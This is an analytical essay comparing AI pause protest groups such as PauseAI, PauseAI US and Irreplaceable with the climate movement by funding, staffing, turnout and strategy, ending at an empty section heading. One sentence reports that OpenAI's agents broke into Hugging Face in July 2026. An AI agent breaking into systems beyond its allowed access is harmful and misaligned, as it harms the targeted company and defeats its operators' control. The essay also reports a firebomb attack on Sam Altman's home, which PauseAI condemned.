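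The known institutional funders of PauseAI US are the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. PauseAI US has not disclosed how much either gave. It also has a page on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. One donor gave $90,000 there around late 2024, and the group withdrew a total of $100,000. If that gift counted as 2024 income, it made up almost a third of the year's total.

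The staff mostly help volunteers do the work. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, or about 17 groups per current employee. It trains local leaders to hold public events, collect petition signatures and arrange meetings with members of Congress. It reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. In mid-2026 one employee said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. The group also seeks press coverage of the idea of a pause.

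PauseAI US recorded supporters' calls to their representatives on a Google form that supporters had to fill in separately, and many calls probably went unrecorded. It asked donors for $10,000 to pay for two years of software that would connect the calls and count them automatically. Nine supporters had given $6,375.

The same appeal says that 500 calls went toward stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from a bill. But governors, state attorneys general and many larger organizations had also opposed it, so the 500 calls are unlikely to have decided the outcome.

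### Why some funders have declined

Large funders rarely explain publicly why they turned a group down, so most of the stated reasons come from the groups and from smaller donors. Elmore says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, refused to explore a pause either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She thinks it refused because it wanted Anthropic to succeed, but she does not report the reasons it gave her.

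Her suspicion has some basis, since Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. But a financial interest in Anthropic does not always stop a donor from funding pause advocacy. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, and the fund he finances has supported PauseAI US. A funder could also have refused because it doubted that protest would work or thought other applicants were slightly better.

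Elmore says effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the whole strategy. If funders wait for large crowds before they pay for organizers, a group may never get to show them what organizers could do. She did not take part in an effective altruism donation contest in late 2025, partly because her father was dying. The year before, she had spent a lot of time answering donors' questions and ranked well, but won no prize money. Some readers donated separately.

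In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, one donor wrote that PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but that they had not given, because companies in the United States and China develop the most advanced AI and PauseAI does not operate in either country. The donor guessed that campaigning in the United States was about three times as likely to produce a treaty as campaigning in Australia, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that their government has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, so it could help bring the two together. The donor's objection is still a reason to prefer PauseAI US to PauseAI, unless the American group uses its money much less effectively.

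A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, thought PauseAI was worth funding but questioned whether public pressure was necessary. He said that people with contacts in the White House might have much more influence, and cited a recent US ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which happened without any visible public campaign. Fournes answered that a president can undo such a decision as quickly as he made it, and that a movement makes a policy last. That is a reasonable case for a movement in the long run, but it is less persuasive to donors who expect dangerous AI within two or three years.

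The same commenter cited the far greater support for a similar statement by the Future of Life Institute as evidence that PauseAI had a weak reputation. Fournes instead blamed PauseAI's limited reach. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, and he said ControlAI, which also appeals to the public, had about ten times PauseAI's budget. Money and reputation both affect how many people sign, so the difference in signatures doesn't show who is right.

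AI safety donors may also fear that a mass movement will lose interest in the risk they care about most. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other complaints about AI. One attendee of the February march in London said PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI tries to control this with a common message and the power to withdraw its name from a chapter. A broader message may bring in more people, so donors may have to choose between a larger movement and a more focused one.

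### The surge of August and September 2026

Da Rui and Fournes wrote in June that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, although some chapters had room. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Then two news stories brought in many more. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

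| Period | Volunteer sign-ups per week |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | about 46 |
| After the Hugging Face attack | about 100 |
| Week of Coxon's warning | 681 |

The later numbers come from Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a copy of a Guardian article. A Croatian news story, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, also credits them to the Guardian. Foot says "tens of thousands" signed up to the British campaign, but that must be a different count, which may include people who only joined a mailing list or signed a petition.

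In the week of Coxon's warning, PauseAI received 681 applications, more than it normally gets in three months. A half-hour conversation with each applicant would have taken one employee more than eight weeks. Volunteers could share that work, and Fournes said many had suddenly decided to give much more of their time. But new volunteers need someone to give them a task while they are still interested, and a small staff can do this for only a few people at once.

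PauseAI had prepared for such a moment by building a first version of a system for responding quickly to news, which it had used once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model. In the week of the warning, it organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin. Joseph Miller, who had suspended his doctoral studies to run the British chapter, said handing out leaflets at a London subway station had never been so easy, because people came up to talk to him.

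It is harder to tell how many of the new people stayed. PauseAI UK led another march in London on 21 November, and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds. PauseAI's turnout had probably grown somewhat, since only half of the marchers in February had come from PauseAI. But the crowd was small compared with the number of people who had signed up to the British campaign two months earlier. Many of those who signed up may have lived far from London or never intended to march. Others might have come if an organizer had called them, but PauseAI has not published how many received a call.

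PauseAI also continued past the month when its money was due to run out. Fournes was still speaking as its chief executive in October, when it had groups in 17 countries. The November march took place almost five months after central funding for the British chapter was due to end. New donations may have arrived during the surge, but neither organization has named a donor who covered the shortfall. Volunteers can organize a march for very little money, so the march does not show whether the staff were still being paid.

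## Newer AI protest groups, their backers and their climate organizers

While PauseAI was trying to raise enough money to pay its staff beyond October 2026, a new American group called Irreplaceable was offering temporary organizers $2,000 a week. Several other groups were also protesting against AI. Most had started protesting in late 2025 or later and had little visible funding.

### Groups in London and San Francisco

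Harry Atkinson set up Pull The Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Its first big event was a London march with PauseAI in February 2026, which passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. The march ended in an "assembly", where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Extinction Rebellion uses a similar format. The format suits a group whose supporters disagree about what is wrong with AI, because they can take part without settling on one complaint.

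Three of the groups have protested mainly in San Francisco. Stop AI has the most radical demand. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and to shut down OpenAI. It was active by the summer of 2025, when *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed its twice-weekly meetings in bars in San Francisco and Berkeley.

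QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT. It gained attention in early 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, while its rival Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its AI. Futurism's *Against the Machine* reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300%, but that only about fifty people came to a QuitGPT protest at OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* put what seems to be the same crowd at about three dozen. A boycott can reach many people who would never attend a protest, because deleting an app takes a few seconds.

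Michaël Trazzi's Stop the AI Race has drawn larger crowds. Trazzi, a former AI researcher, became known in 2025 for a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Nearly 200 people joined his march in San Francisco in March 2026, and about 400 came to another on 11 July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). At that time the group's only demand was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. It has since also called for a treaty between the United States and China.

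Crowd counts for the different groups cannot simply be added together. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that members of PauseAI and QuitGPT took part in the march in March, so some of the same people probably appear in several groups' counts.

ControlAI has more money than these groups, though it seems not to have published a recent budget. Fournes said it had about ten times PauseAI's budget, which would be up to $2 million a year if he meant PauseAI's average since 2023. ControlAI briefs politicians and tries to reach the public through people who make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes such videos as a change of strategy for AI safety advocates, whose donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade trying to convince elite institutions. A video counts as mobilization only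 if it gets viewers to do something, such as write to a legislator.

### Who pays for Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, according to *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* in Protos, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency. Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded 350.org. He later worked at the American Civil Liberties Union and Climate United, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026).

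Irreplaceable sums up its demands as "a say, a stake and a slowdown". It wants the public to decide how AI is used and to share in the economic benefits, and it wants to prevent AI systems that threaten human existence. On its website, the group calls itself a people-powered movement and asks for donations but does not name any funders.

Irreplaceable had substantial money before the public could donate. In the summer of 2026, a job advertisement for an *Organizing Director* offered $150,000 to $175,000 a year at a new AI group "with real resources behind it". The advertisement does not name the group, but it describes the staff in the same words as the profile that Irreplaceable posted on the job site Idealist, which also listed this position.

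An earlier advertisement, *Executive Director* (2026), probably came from the same organization. It offered a salary of $250,000 to $300,000 to lead an unnamed left-of-center group that aimed to win federal AI legislation by 2030. The group's three demands closely match those in Irreplaceable's profile, and it already had "real funding" and "serious backers".

If both advertisements were for Irreplaceable, the two positions would cost between $400,000 and $475,000 a year before benefits. PauseAI US planned to spend $440,000 in total in 2026. The early climate group 350.org paid its executive director only about $50,000 in 2025 dollars, including benefits, in its first full year after the merger with 1Sky.

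The *Executive Director* advertisement also describes the new group as a spin-off from Humans First, which it calls "the bipartisan effort that launched this fight". Humans First had become the conservative arm, and the new organization was to build a movement on the left. Humans First campaigns against data centers and presents itself as an "America First" organization.

Protos traces Irreplaceable to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Protos, The Atlantic identified Jeremy Ornstein as a strategist who worked for both organizations at once. Protos also cites a post in which the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced Ornstein and said Irreplaceable had originated from the Center.

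There is better evidence that the Center and Irreplaceable share an employee than that the Center created or funds Irreplaceable. A strategist can work for two groups without one funding the other, and a fellowship founder may know only second-hand how the group began. The two accounts of Irreplaceable's origins could both be true if the Center also helped start Humans First, but neither account shows that it did.

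Tax returns may not show who funds Irreplaceable. The 2026 returns for its Education Fund and Action Fund may not appear until late 2027, and they need not name donors publicly.

### What climate organizers brought with them

AI protest groups have gained experienced people and a way of organizing from the climate movement. Irreplaceable organized its first national protest, a student walkout on 20 October 2026, in a similar way to 350.org's 2009 day of action, which Aroneanu helped coordinate.

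According to Irreplaceable's job listing *Distributed Organizer*, each temporary organizer would look after about a dozen "flagship" campuses, finding students to lead the walkouts, meeting them regularly and helping when a college objected or too few people signed up. Irreplaceable therefore paid for more direct recruitment than 350.org had in 2009, though students at other campuses could still start a walkout on their own and ask for coaching.

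Its organizing director was to build something longer lasting, including a "leadership ladder" that would take a supporter from a first click online to hosting a house party and then running a local team. In Hahrie Han's terms, the October walkout was mobilizing and the ladder would be organizing. Sunrise had struggled with organizing when its membership grew quickly after 2018.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* also resembles the plan that Sunrise's founders wrote before their launch. Each has a stage for every year and is meant to have a movement ready when a new president takes office.

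| Year of the plan | Sunrise | Irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2017: launch | 2026: recruit people angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and harm to children |
| Second | 2018: make climate an issue in the midterms | 2027: agree on a federal agenda with labor, consumer, child safety and climate groups |
| Third | 2019: spread a sense of urgency | 2028: press every politician to endorse its demands |
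| Fourth | 2020: work in the election | 2029: push for a law in the new president's first hundred days |
| Fifth | 2021: mass noncooperation | 2030: binding rules in force by 1 January |

Irreplaceable allows more time to form alliances and does not plan to end with mass noncooperation. Its plan also depends on an election two years away, and the result could force a rewrite, as the 2016 result did for Sunrise.

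Sunrise itself has started protesting against AI companies. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students rallied at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, and police arrested several of them, according to Common Dreams (2026). The protesters were worried about jobs, clean drinking water and the AI industry's spending on elections. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterms. These complaints fit Sunrise's wider campaign against billionaires' political power and do not depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

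Sunrise had also used school walkouts earlier that year. It announced in *100,000+ Students to Walk Out Alongside Workers in Largest One-Day Strike* (2026) that more than 100,000 students were leaving their classrooms on 1 May to protest against living costs, war and inaction on climate. It published that figure at 9:26 a.m. Eastern time, when the school day had barely begun in much of the country, so the figure is better read as a forecast than as a count.

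Climate organizers have moved to AI protest, but there is less sign that climate money has moved with them, apart from the Climate Emergency Fund's grants for data center campaigns. If Irreplaceable's reported links to the Center for AI Safety reflect where its money comes from, AI safety donors are paying people who learned to organize in the climate movement.

### The walkouts of 20 October

Irreplaceable launched less than eight weeks before its student walkout. Its application form, *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, offered six-to-eight-week contracts starting 1 September, at $2,000 a week for full-time work. According to the form, students at more than 100 colleges would walk out with one demand, to "pause AI and bring it under public control", and would vote in the midterm elections two weeks later.

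If each organizer covered a dozen campuses, 100 campuses would need eight or nine organizers. Paying them full time for six to eight weeks would cost roughly $100,000 to $145,000. The amount may have been lower, since some organizers could work part time and some campuses were to sign up on their own. Even so, this would be a large sum for PauseAI, which has spent less than $200,000 a year on average. The pay was eight to ten times the living allowance in Sunrise's 2018 fellowship, after adjusting for inflation.

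By the day of the walkout, the group expected about half as many campuses. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* gives Irreplaceable's own figure of more than 50, and WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* also reports that organizers expected more than 50 locations. Both figures are for planned walkouts, not confirmed ones.

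If Irreplaceable hired all the organizers that 100 campuses would need and 50 campuses took part, the organizers' wages came to $2,000 to $2,900 per participating campus. 350.org's entire reported revenue in 2009 was about $480 per event in 2025 dollars. However, 350.org had a year to prepare and counted a photograph of a few people as an event. A walkout during classes requires more of participants, so it may need more help from organizers.

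National turnout is uncertain. TGCOM24's *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico*, an Italian news report, says that thousands of students protested across 31 states but gives no source for either number. Irreplaceable seems not to have published its own count. If 50 campuses drew an average of 40 people each, the total would be 2,000, barely enough to justify "thousands". A few large events could raise that total considerably.

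A local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, sponsored the Boston rally, and organizers expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other universities (Boston 25 News, 2026). Some Northeastern students walked out, and other demonstrators gathered at the State House. The president of the state's largest teachers' union used the occasion to ask for "schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News, 2026).

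Other protests adapted the national demand to local concerns. At Florida A&M University, students worked with Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, and talked mostly about AI surveillance. In Denver, the organizer rallied protesters outside the state's utility commission and called for a moratorium and rules for data centers. At the Colorado School of Mines, the student organizer was studying environmental engineering and saw AI as a threat to climate justice, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. She also mentioned classmates who used AI to cheat and programmers who feared not finding jobs.

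This flexibility probably made recruitment easier, but it weakened the message. A politician who saw the Denver rally could respond with a data center law that did nothing to slow the development of more capable models. The demands are also easy to confuse. FOX 5 DC's headline on the Howard University protest was about freezing data centers, but the organizers in its story wanted to freeze AI development itself.

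On the same day, a few dozen students at San Diego State University marched to demand that the California State University system end its contract with OpenAI. According to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026), the system had renewed the contract for three years at a cost of $39 million after cutting jobs during a budget crisis. KPBS's article does not mention Irreplaceable, so it is unclear whether the march was part of the national walkout.

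A month later, nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut. The school had used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel, who did not want companies to train AI on his image. He and a classmate, Ash Emka, planned a petition and then the walkout, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026).

The New Haven students had a specific complaint and knew who could fix it. A national pause is much harder to win, and a college president cannot grant it. This may help explain how two students without a paid organizer drew a larger crowd than the San Diego march, although reporters are also more likely to notice a walkout that goes well.

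### Whether paid organizing makes the protests artificial

Critics accuse Irreplaceable and Humans First of astroturfing, or presenting a campaign created by wealthy backers as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Protos points to the $2,000 a week, the undisclosed donors and the links to effective altruism. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who supported effective altruism, but offers no evidence connecting him or his money to Irreplaceable.

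The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot* alleges that a small network of effective altruists in San Francisco conceived and funded Humans First, put conservatives in charge publicly and kept control of its operations. The Dossier is openly hostile to the group. The article claims that the columnist Virginia Heffernan conceded its facts in The New Republic. By the article's own summary, she wrote that effective altruists had fostered the group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them, which she considered honest coalition-building.

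That would support his account of how Humans First began, but it contradicts his claim that the founders still control it. The *Executive Director* advertisement is better evidence about the origins because it comes from people involved in the project. Its description of separate conservative and left-of-center arms suggests that somebody planned campaigns for both political sides. The advertisement is not evidence of who makes decisions at Humans First now.

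The objection to paying organizers is the weakest part of the charge. The job listing offers pay to people who recruit and coach student leaders, not to students for walking out. Climate groups have also used paid organizers for years. The Wallace Global Fund paid dozens of them to work with students on fossil fuel divestment. Critics made a similar charge against 350.org over its early foundation grants.

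There is also good evidence that people were angry about AI before anyone paid to organize them. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026), a New York Times report, describes an Indiana couple who learned that a company would build a data center 300 yards from their home and started a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. In Idaho, a musician and his wife formed a group to call for AI laws after he discovered that AI had made songs from copyrighted music. None of the four had been politically active before.

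The critics have a stronger point that donors may want something different from what brings people to protests. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI. Irreplaceable plans to recruit people in 2026 through issues they already care about, such as jobs and electric bills. A donor who mainly fears human extinction could pay for that recruiting in the hope of gaining supporters for a law against dangerous AI.

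Irreplaceable is open about this goal and lists the slowdown as one of three demands on its website. Unions and environmental groups have often worked together for different reasons, and doing so isn't dishonest. But if Congress offered strict limits on dangerous AI in exchange for dropping protections for workers, Irreplaceable's donors and members might disagree about whether to accept.

Members cannot judge how much influence donors would have on that decision without knowing who the donors are. Some donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, given the Trump administration's threats to investigate people who fund protests. But their anonymity puts Irreplaceable's members in the same position as the Sierra Club's members when the club concealed that it was taking money from the gas industry.

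## Which stage of the climate movement AI pause groups resemble

Irreplaceable has hired people who helped build 350.org and Sunrise, but those hires do not put the AI groups at the same stage as those organizations. PauseAI is about as old as Sunrise was in 2020, but its budget is closer to Sunrise's in 2017, the year Sunrise launched.

The table gives amounts in 2025 dollars, except that those for 2026 are unadjusted.

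| Group and year | Time since launch | Annual spending | Paid staff | Largest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350.org, 2009 | 1–2 years | about $2.5 million (revenue) | about 12 | 5,200 events in one day |
| Sunrise, 2016 | not yet launched | about $120,000 | 1 | none |
| Sunrise, 2018 | 20 months | about $1.4 million | 16, plus 85 fellows | 1,500 people at sit-ins |
| Sunrise, 2020 | over 3 years | about $8 million | not published | none comparable during the pandemic |
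| PauseAI, June 2026 | 3 years | under $200,000 on average | 3 executives and several organizers | about 300 people, with Pull The Plug |
| PauseAI US, 2025 | 2 years | about $440,000 | 3 | no count published |
| Irreplaceable, late 2026 | 3 months | perhaps $500,000 or more | not published | walkouts planned on over 50 campuses |

The figure for 350.org is its reported revenue, which cannot be confirmed from tax records. The figure for Irreplaceable is the estimated wages of its campus organizers plus two senior salaries, taken from job advertisements that were probably Irreplaceable's. It leaves out all other staff and costs.

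PauseAI is about as old as Sunrise was in 2020, but Sunrise was spending about 40 times as much as PauseAI. 350.org was roughly four years old in its first full year after merging with 1Sky, when it spent about 20 times as much as PauseAI.

PauseAI's budget falls between those of U.S. Climate Plan in 2016 and Sunrise in 2017, when Sunrise's two entities spent about $345,000 in 2025 dollars. PauseAI US spends slightly more than Sunrise did that year. PauseAI's paid team, probably six to eight people, is about half the size of 350.org's in 2009.

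Measured by the size of a single gathering, PauseAI has already matched the protest that made Sunrise famous, since more people joined the London march in February 2026 than the sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office. But PauseAI has organized in far fewer places at once than Step It Up did. In May 2024 PauseAI counted protests in 14 cities, including one in London with about 20 people, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Step It Up's rehearsal in November 2006 reached 30 places in Vermont alone. Irreplaceable's walkout was larger than that rehearsal but much smaller than the 1,400 rallies that followed five months later.

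Budget is the most useful of these measures for judging whether small crowds show a lack of interest. Sunrise was still little known when it had as much money as PauseAI US has now, so a march of 300 people is a respectable result for a group with less money than that.

### Sunrise and PauseAI, dollar for dollar

In December 2018, Sunrise officials said the group had raised about $1 million, most likely over the 20 months since its launch. PauseAI operated for about 37 months, from May 2023 to June 2026, on less than $600,000.

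| | Sunrise | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 2025 dollars | about $1.3 million | under $600,000 |
| Per year | $780,000 | under $195,000 |
| Paid staff at the end | 16 | 6 to 8 (estimate) |
| Per staff member per year | $49,000 | $24,000 to $32,000 |
| People at the largest action | 1,500 | 300 |
| Total per participant | about $870 | about $2,000 |

Sunrise had about four times as much money per year as PauseAI, and this ratio is fairly reliable. It rises to about 4.4 if we use the spending in Sunrise's 2017 and 2018 tax returns, and falls to about 3.4 if we value Maxime Fournes's two years of unpaid work for PauseAI at $50,000 a year. The second adjustment favors PauseAI because it doesn't count the unpaid work of Sunrise's founders.

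The per-staff figures are less reliable because they divide average income by final staff numbers, and both groups hired most of their staff late. PauseAI now needs at least $300,000 a year, or about $37,000 to $50,000 for each of its six to eight staff. That is close to Sunrise's per-staff figure, so Sunrise's extra money mostly paid for more people.

PauseAI US's total spending comes to about $147,000 a year per employee, much more than Sunrise's did. Sunrise could afford 16 staff partly because it paid them very little. An AI group that paid similarly low wages could hire more organizers, though fewer people could afford to take the jobs.

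Either group can have the lower cost per participant, depending on who is counted. Counting only the 200 people at the Pelosi sit-in raises Sunrise's figure to $6,500. Counting only PauseAI's half of the London march raises its figure to $4,000, but Pull The Plug told Transformer that 500 people came over the whole day, and using that count would lower the figure to $1,200. Press counts also differ by a factor of two for the July march in San Francisco, which Financial Express put at about 400 people and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put at over 200.

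Participants also showed different levels of commitment. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress political leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Risking arrest in a congressional office shows more commitment than marching through London on a Saturday.

Comparing spending per local group is somewhat fairer. Sunrise's $1.3 million was about $50,000 for each of the 25 hubs it had before the sit-in, or $13,000 for each of the 100 it had three weeks later. PauseAI US has founded more than 50 local groups and spent about $690,000 in 2024 and 2025. Including half of its planned 2026 spending, that is about $18,000 per group. PauseAI US therefore seems to have started groups more cheaply than Sunrise did before its breakthrough. But neither organization has published how many members its groups typically have, and a group could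 have three or thirty.

### What each movement inherited

Sunrise also had help that does not appear in its budget. Its founders came from the fossil fuel divestment campaign and could draw on groups such as the Sierra Club and 350.org. Environmental groups had spent decades asking Congress for climate laws, so Sunrise did not have to explain the problem from the beginning.

PauseAI started with warnings from experts. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The letter made the idea of a pause familiar, but signing it did not connect people with others nearby who could help organize a protest.

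AI pause groups' first donors came mostly from the technology industry. Organizers of Pull The Plug, which has about 300 members and disrupts industry events, told Formosa Deportiva that even their group has an anonymous funder who works in AI. Most of Sunrise's early donors had no such connection to the fossil fuel industry. A donor who works in AI may understand the danger unusually well, but members could reasonably worry about a conflict of interest.

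Experienced climate organizers joined the AI pause movement later. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion, helped set up Pull The Plug, and Felix De Simone worked in environmental policy before joining PauseAI US.

Irreplaceable has drawn the most on existing organizations. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including Sunrise, the Women's March, the labor union National Nurses United, and Public Citizen, which collected petition signatures for the Texas renewable energy law in the 1990s. Stop the AI Race is also a partner, but PauseAI and PauseAI US are not.

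These partners make Irreplaceable look more like 1Sky, another well-backed coalition for a federal law, than like Sunrise. 1Sky spent about $4 million in 2025 dollars in the year to September 2009. Its member groups struggled to coordinate, and Irreplaceable's partners could too once they have to agree on a bill.

### Whether the AI field resembles climate before 2007

The wider field of AI safety looks much like climate advocacy before 2007. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of private discussion among researchers, executives and policymakers. Many of them avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build dangerous AI. They had some reason to fear this, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

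These insiders won some of what they wanted. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits their approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. Climate advocates had a similar setback when the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

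The money is also unevenly divided. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, almost 90 times PauseAI's average annual budget. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots groups are badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates adds that a group used to scarcity may hold back even when it could achieve something ambitious. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partner groups, and most of the groups in the article wrote their own descriptions. The article is therefore better evidence of what organizers believe than of how much their groups need.

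But parts of the field have moved past that stage. The Future of Life Institute has launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states. The campaign costs over 13 times what PauseAI spent in three years, and it resembles Al Gore's 2008 climate advertising more than anything from the 1990s.

The public is angrier about AI than the size of the protest groups suggests. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net favorability rating among voters than ICE, the federal immigration agency. Pause groups may therefore need to do less persuading than early climate groups did, although many people who dislike AI care more about jobs or electric bills than about extinction.

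The AI safety movement has also been closer to the industry it is trying to restrain. The researcher Daniel Filan remarked that something would seem to have gone wrong if people worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies. De Simone thinks AI safety should learn from the climate movement, which in his view stopped trusting industry decades ago. He is right that AI companies' promises need outside checks, but not all of the climate movement broke with industry that early. As late as 2009, some of the largest environmental organizations were writing climate policy with BP and ConocoPhillips.

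### Who accepts the climate analogy

The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates should copy climate activists. He wrote that nobody in 1970 had a complete plan for solving climate change, but activism was still the right response. His argument is an answer to people who refuse to protest until experts have worked out every detail of a pause, but it is not evidence that every tactic climate activists used would work for AI.

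Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab accepts the analogy with a qualification. She thinks the climate movement benefited from its variety of groups, including some that lobbied investors and others that blocked roads, because they all wanted to limit warming. People who oppose AI have no such common goal. A screenwriter worried about copyright and a researcher worried about extinction may want different laws. PauseAI and PauseAI US try to solve this by welcoming people with different complaints, as long as they support a pause.

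### Scientific agreement

Critics object that climate marchers had a scientific consensus behind them, while AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If AI pause activists copy Extinction Rebellion's tactics too early, bystanders may see them as cranks.

Experts' warnings have become harder to dismiss, however. A United Nations scientific panel on AI has said that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology, according to Yeni Şafak. Formosa Deportiva reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity. This gives AI activists an advantage that climate activists lacked, because oil companies spent years casting doubt on the danger of their products.

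These warnings do not amount to agreement about the odds of catastrophe. But people can support a pause without agreeing on the odds. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could want more time for research, and so could someone who thinks it is 50%. The objection is therefore strongest against activists who claim that disaster is nearly certain. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that a pause will require broad agreement among experts and officials, and they expect other organizations to build most of that agreement.

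### Time

Climate groups had decades to grow, while many pause activists think they have only a few years. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades.

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) proposes the nuclear freeze movement as a better precedent for how quickly a movement can grow. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year, activists in western Massachusetts put the idea to voters in three state senate districts that Ronald Reagan carried, and 59% approved it. A little over two years after Forsberg's proposal, an estimated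 one million people marched to New York's Central Park for a freeze.

A nuclear freeze is also closer to an AI pause than most climate policies are. Under both, rival countries would stop together, and both proposals are simple enough to fit on a placard. Forsberg avoided technical arguments about particular weapons because she thought most people ignored such arguments.

However, people had feared nuclear war for more than thirty years, and peace groups already existed. Reagan's officials frightened the public further by suggesting that the country could recover from such a war. The historian Henry Maar, whom Lovely cites, considers religious groups the movement's most important backers. Churches could offer meeting rooms and members who already trusted each other. A new AI group would have to develop these resources itself or get them from existing organizations.

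The freeze campaign also shows that a movement can hold a huge march without winning its main demand. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted Forsberg's proposal, although they agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles. If dangerous AI arrives within two or three years, as some people expect, even a movement that grows as fast as the freeze did could be too slow.

### Partisan division and violence

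De Simone wants to prevent AI from dividing the parties as climate change has. The writer Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement partly because he expects it to promote simplistic or misguided policies, and he thinks it would put experts' credibility at risk. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, fears that passionate newcomers with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm the people who know it best. His example is the dispute over how much water data centers use.

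The climate record only partly supports the fear about partisanship. Republican senators abandoned the climate bill in 2010, four years before the People's Climate March, so mass protest did not start the division. But Sunrise's decision to work within the Democratic Party may have reinforced it.

AI activists have tried to reach both the left and the right from the beginning. The Future of Life Institute got the conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to endorse 34 principles for AI alongside a teachers' union, an actors' union and Public Citizen. But agreeing on principles is much easier than agreeing on a bill, and the field already has separate campaigns for each side.

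Alex McCoy, who led Humans First's work with the left, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws whether or not safety advocates take part. He argues that if advocates stay away, other groups will decide what those laws contain. This is a strong argument for political organizing in general but a weaker one for public protest, because lobbyists can also influence a bill.

Leicht also worries that a popular movement would tie careful organizations to extremists. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

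Transformer points out that decades of alarming climate messages did not lead to comparable attacks on oil executives, and argues that organizing gives frightened people a peaceful way to act. That seems plausible, but climate activists usually warned of harm that would unfold over decades. Someone who believes humanity has only a few years left may feel more desperate, so the climate record is only limited reassurance.

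### Whether money comes before growth

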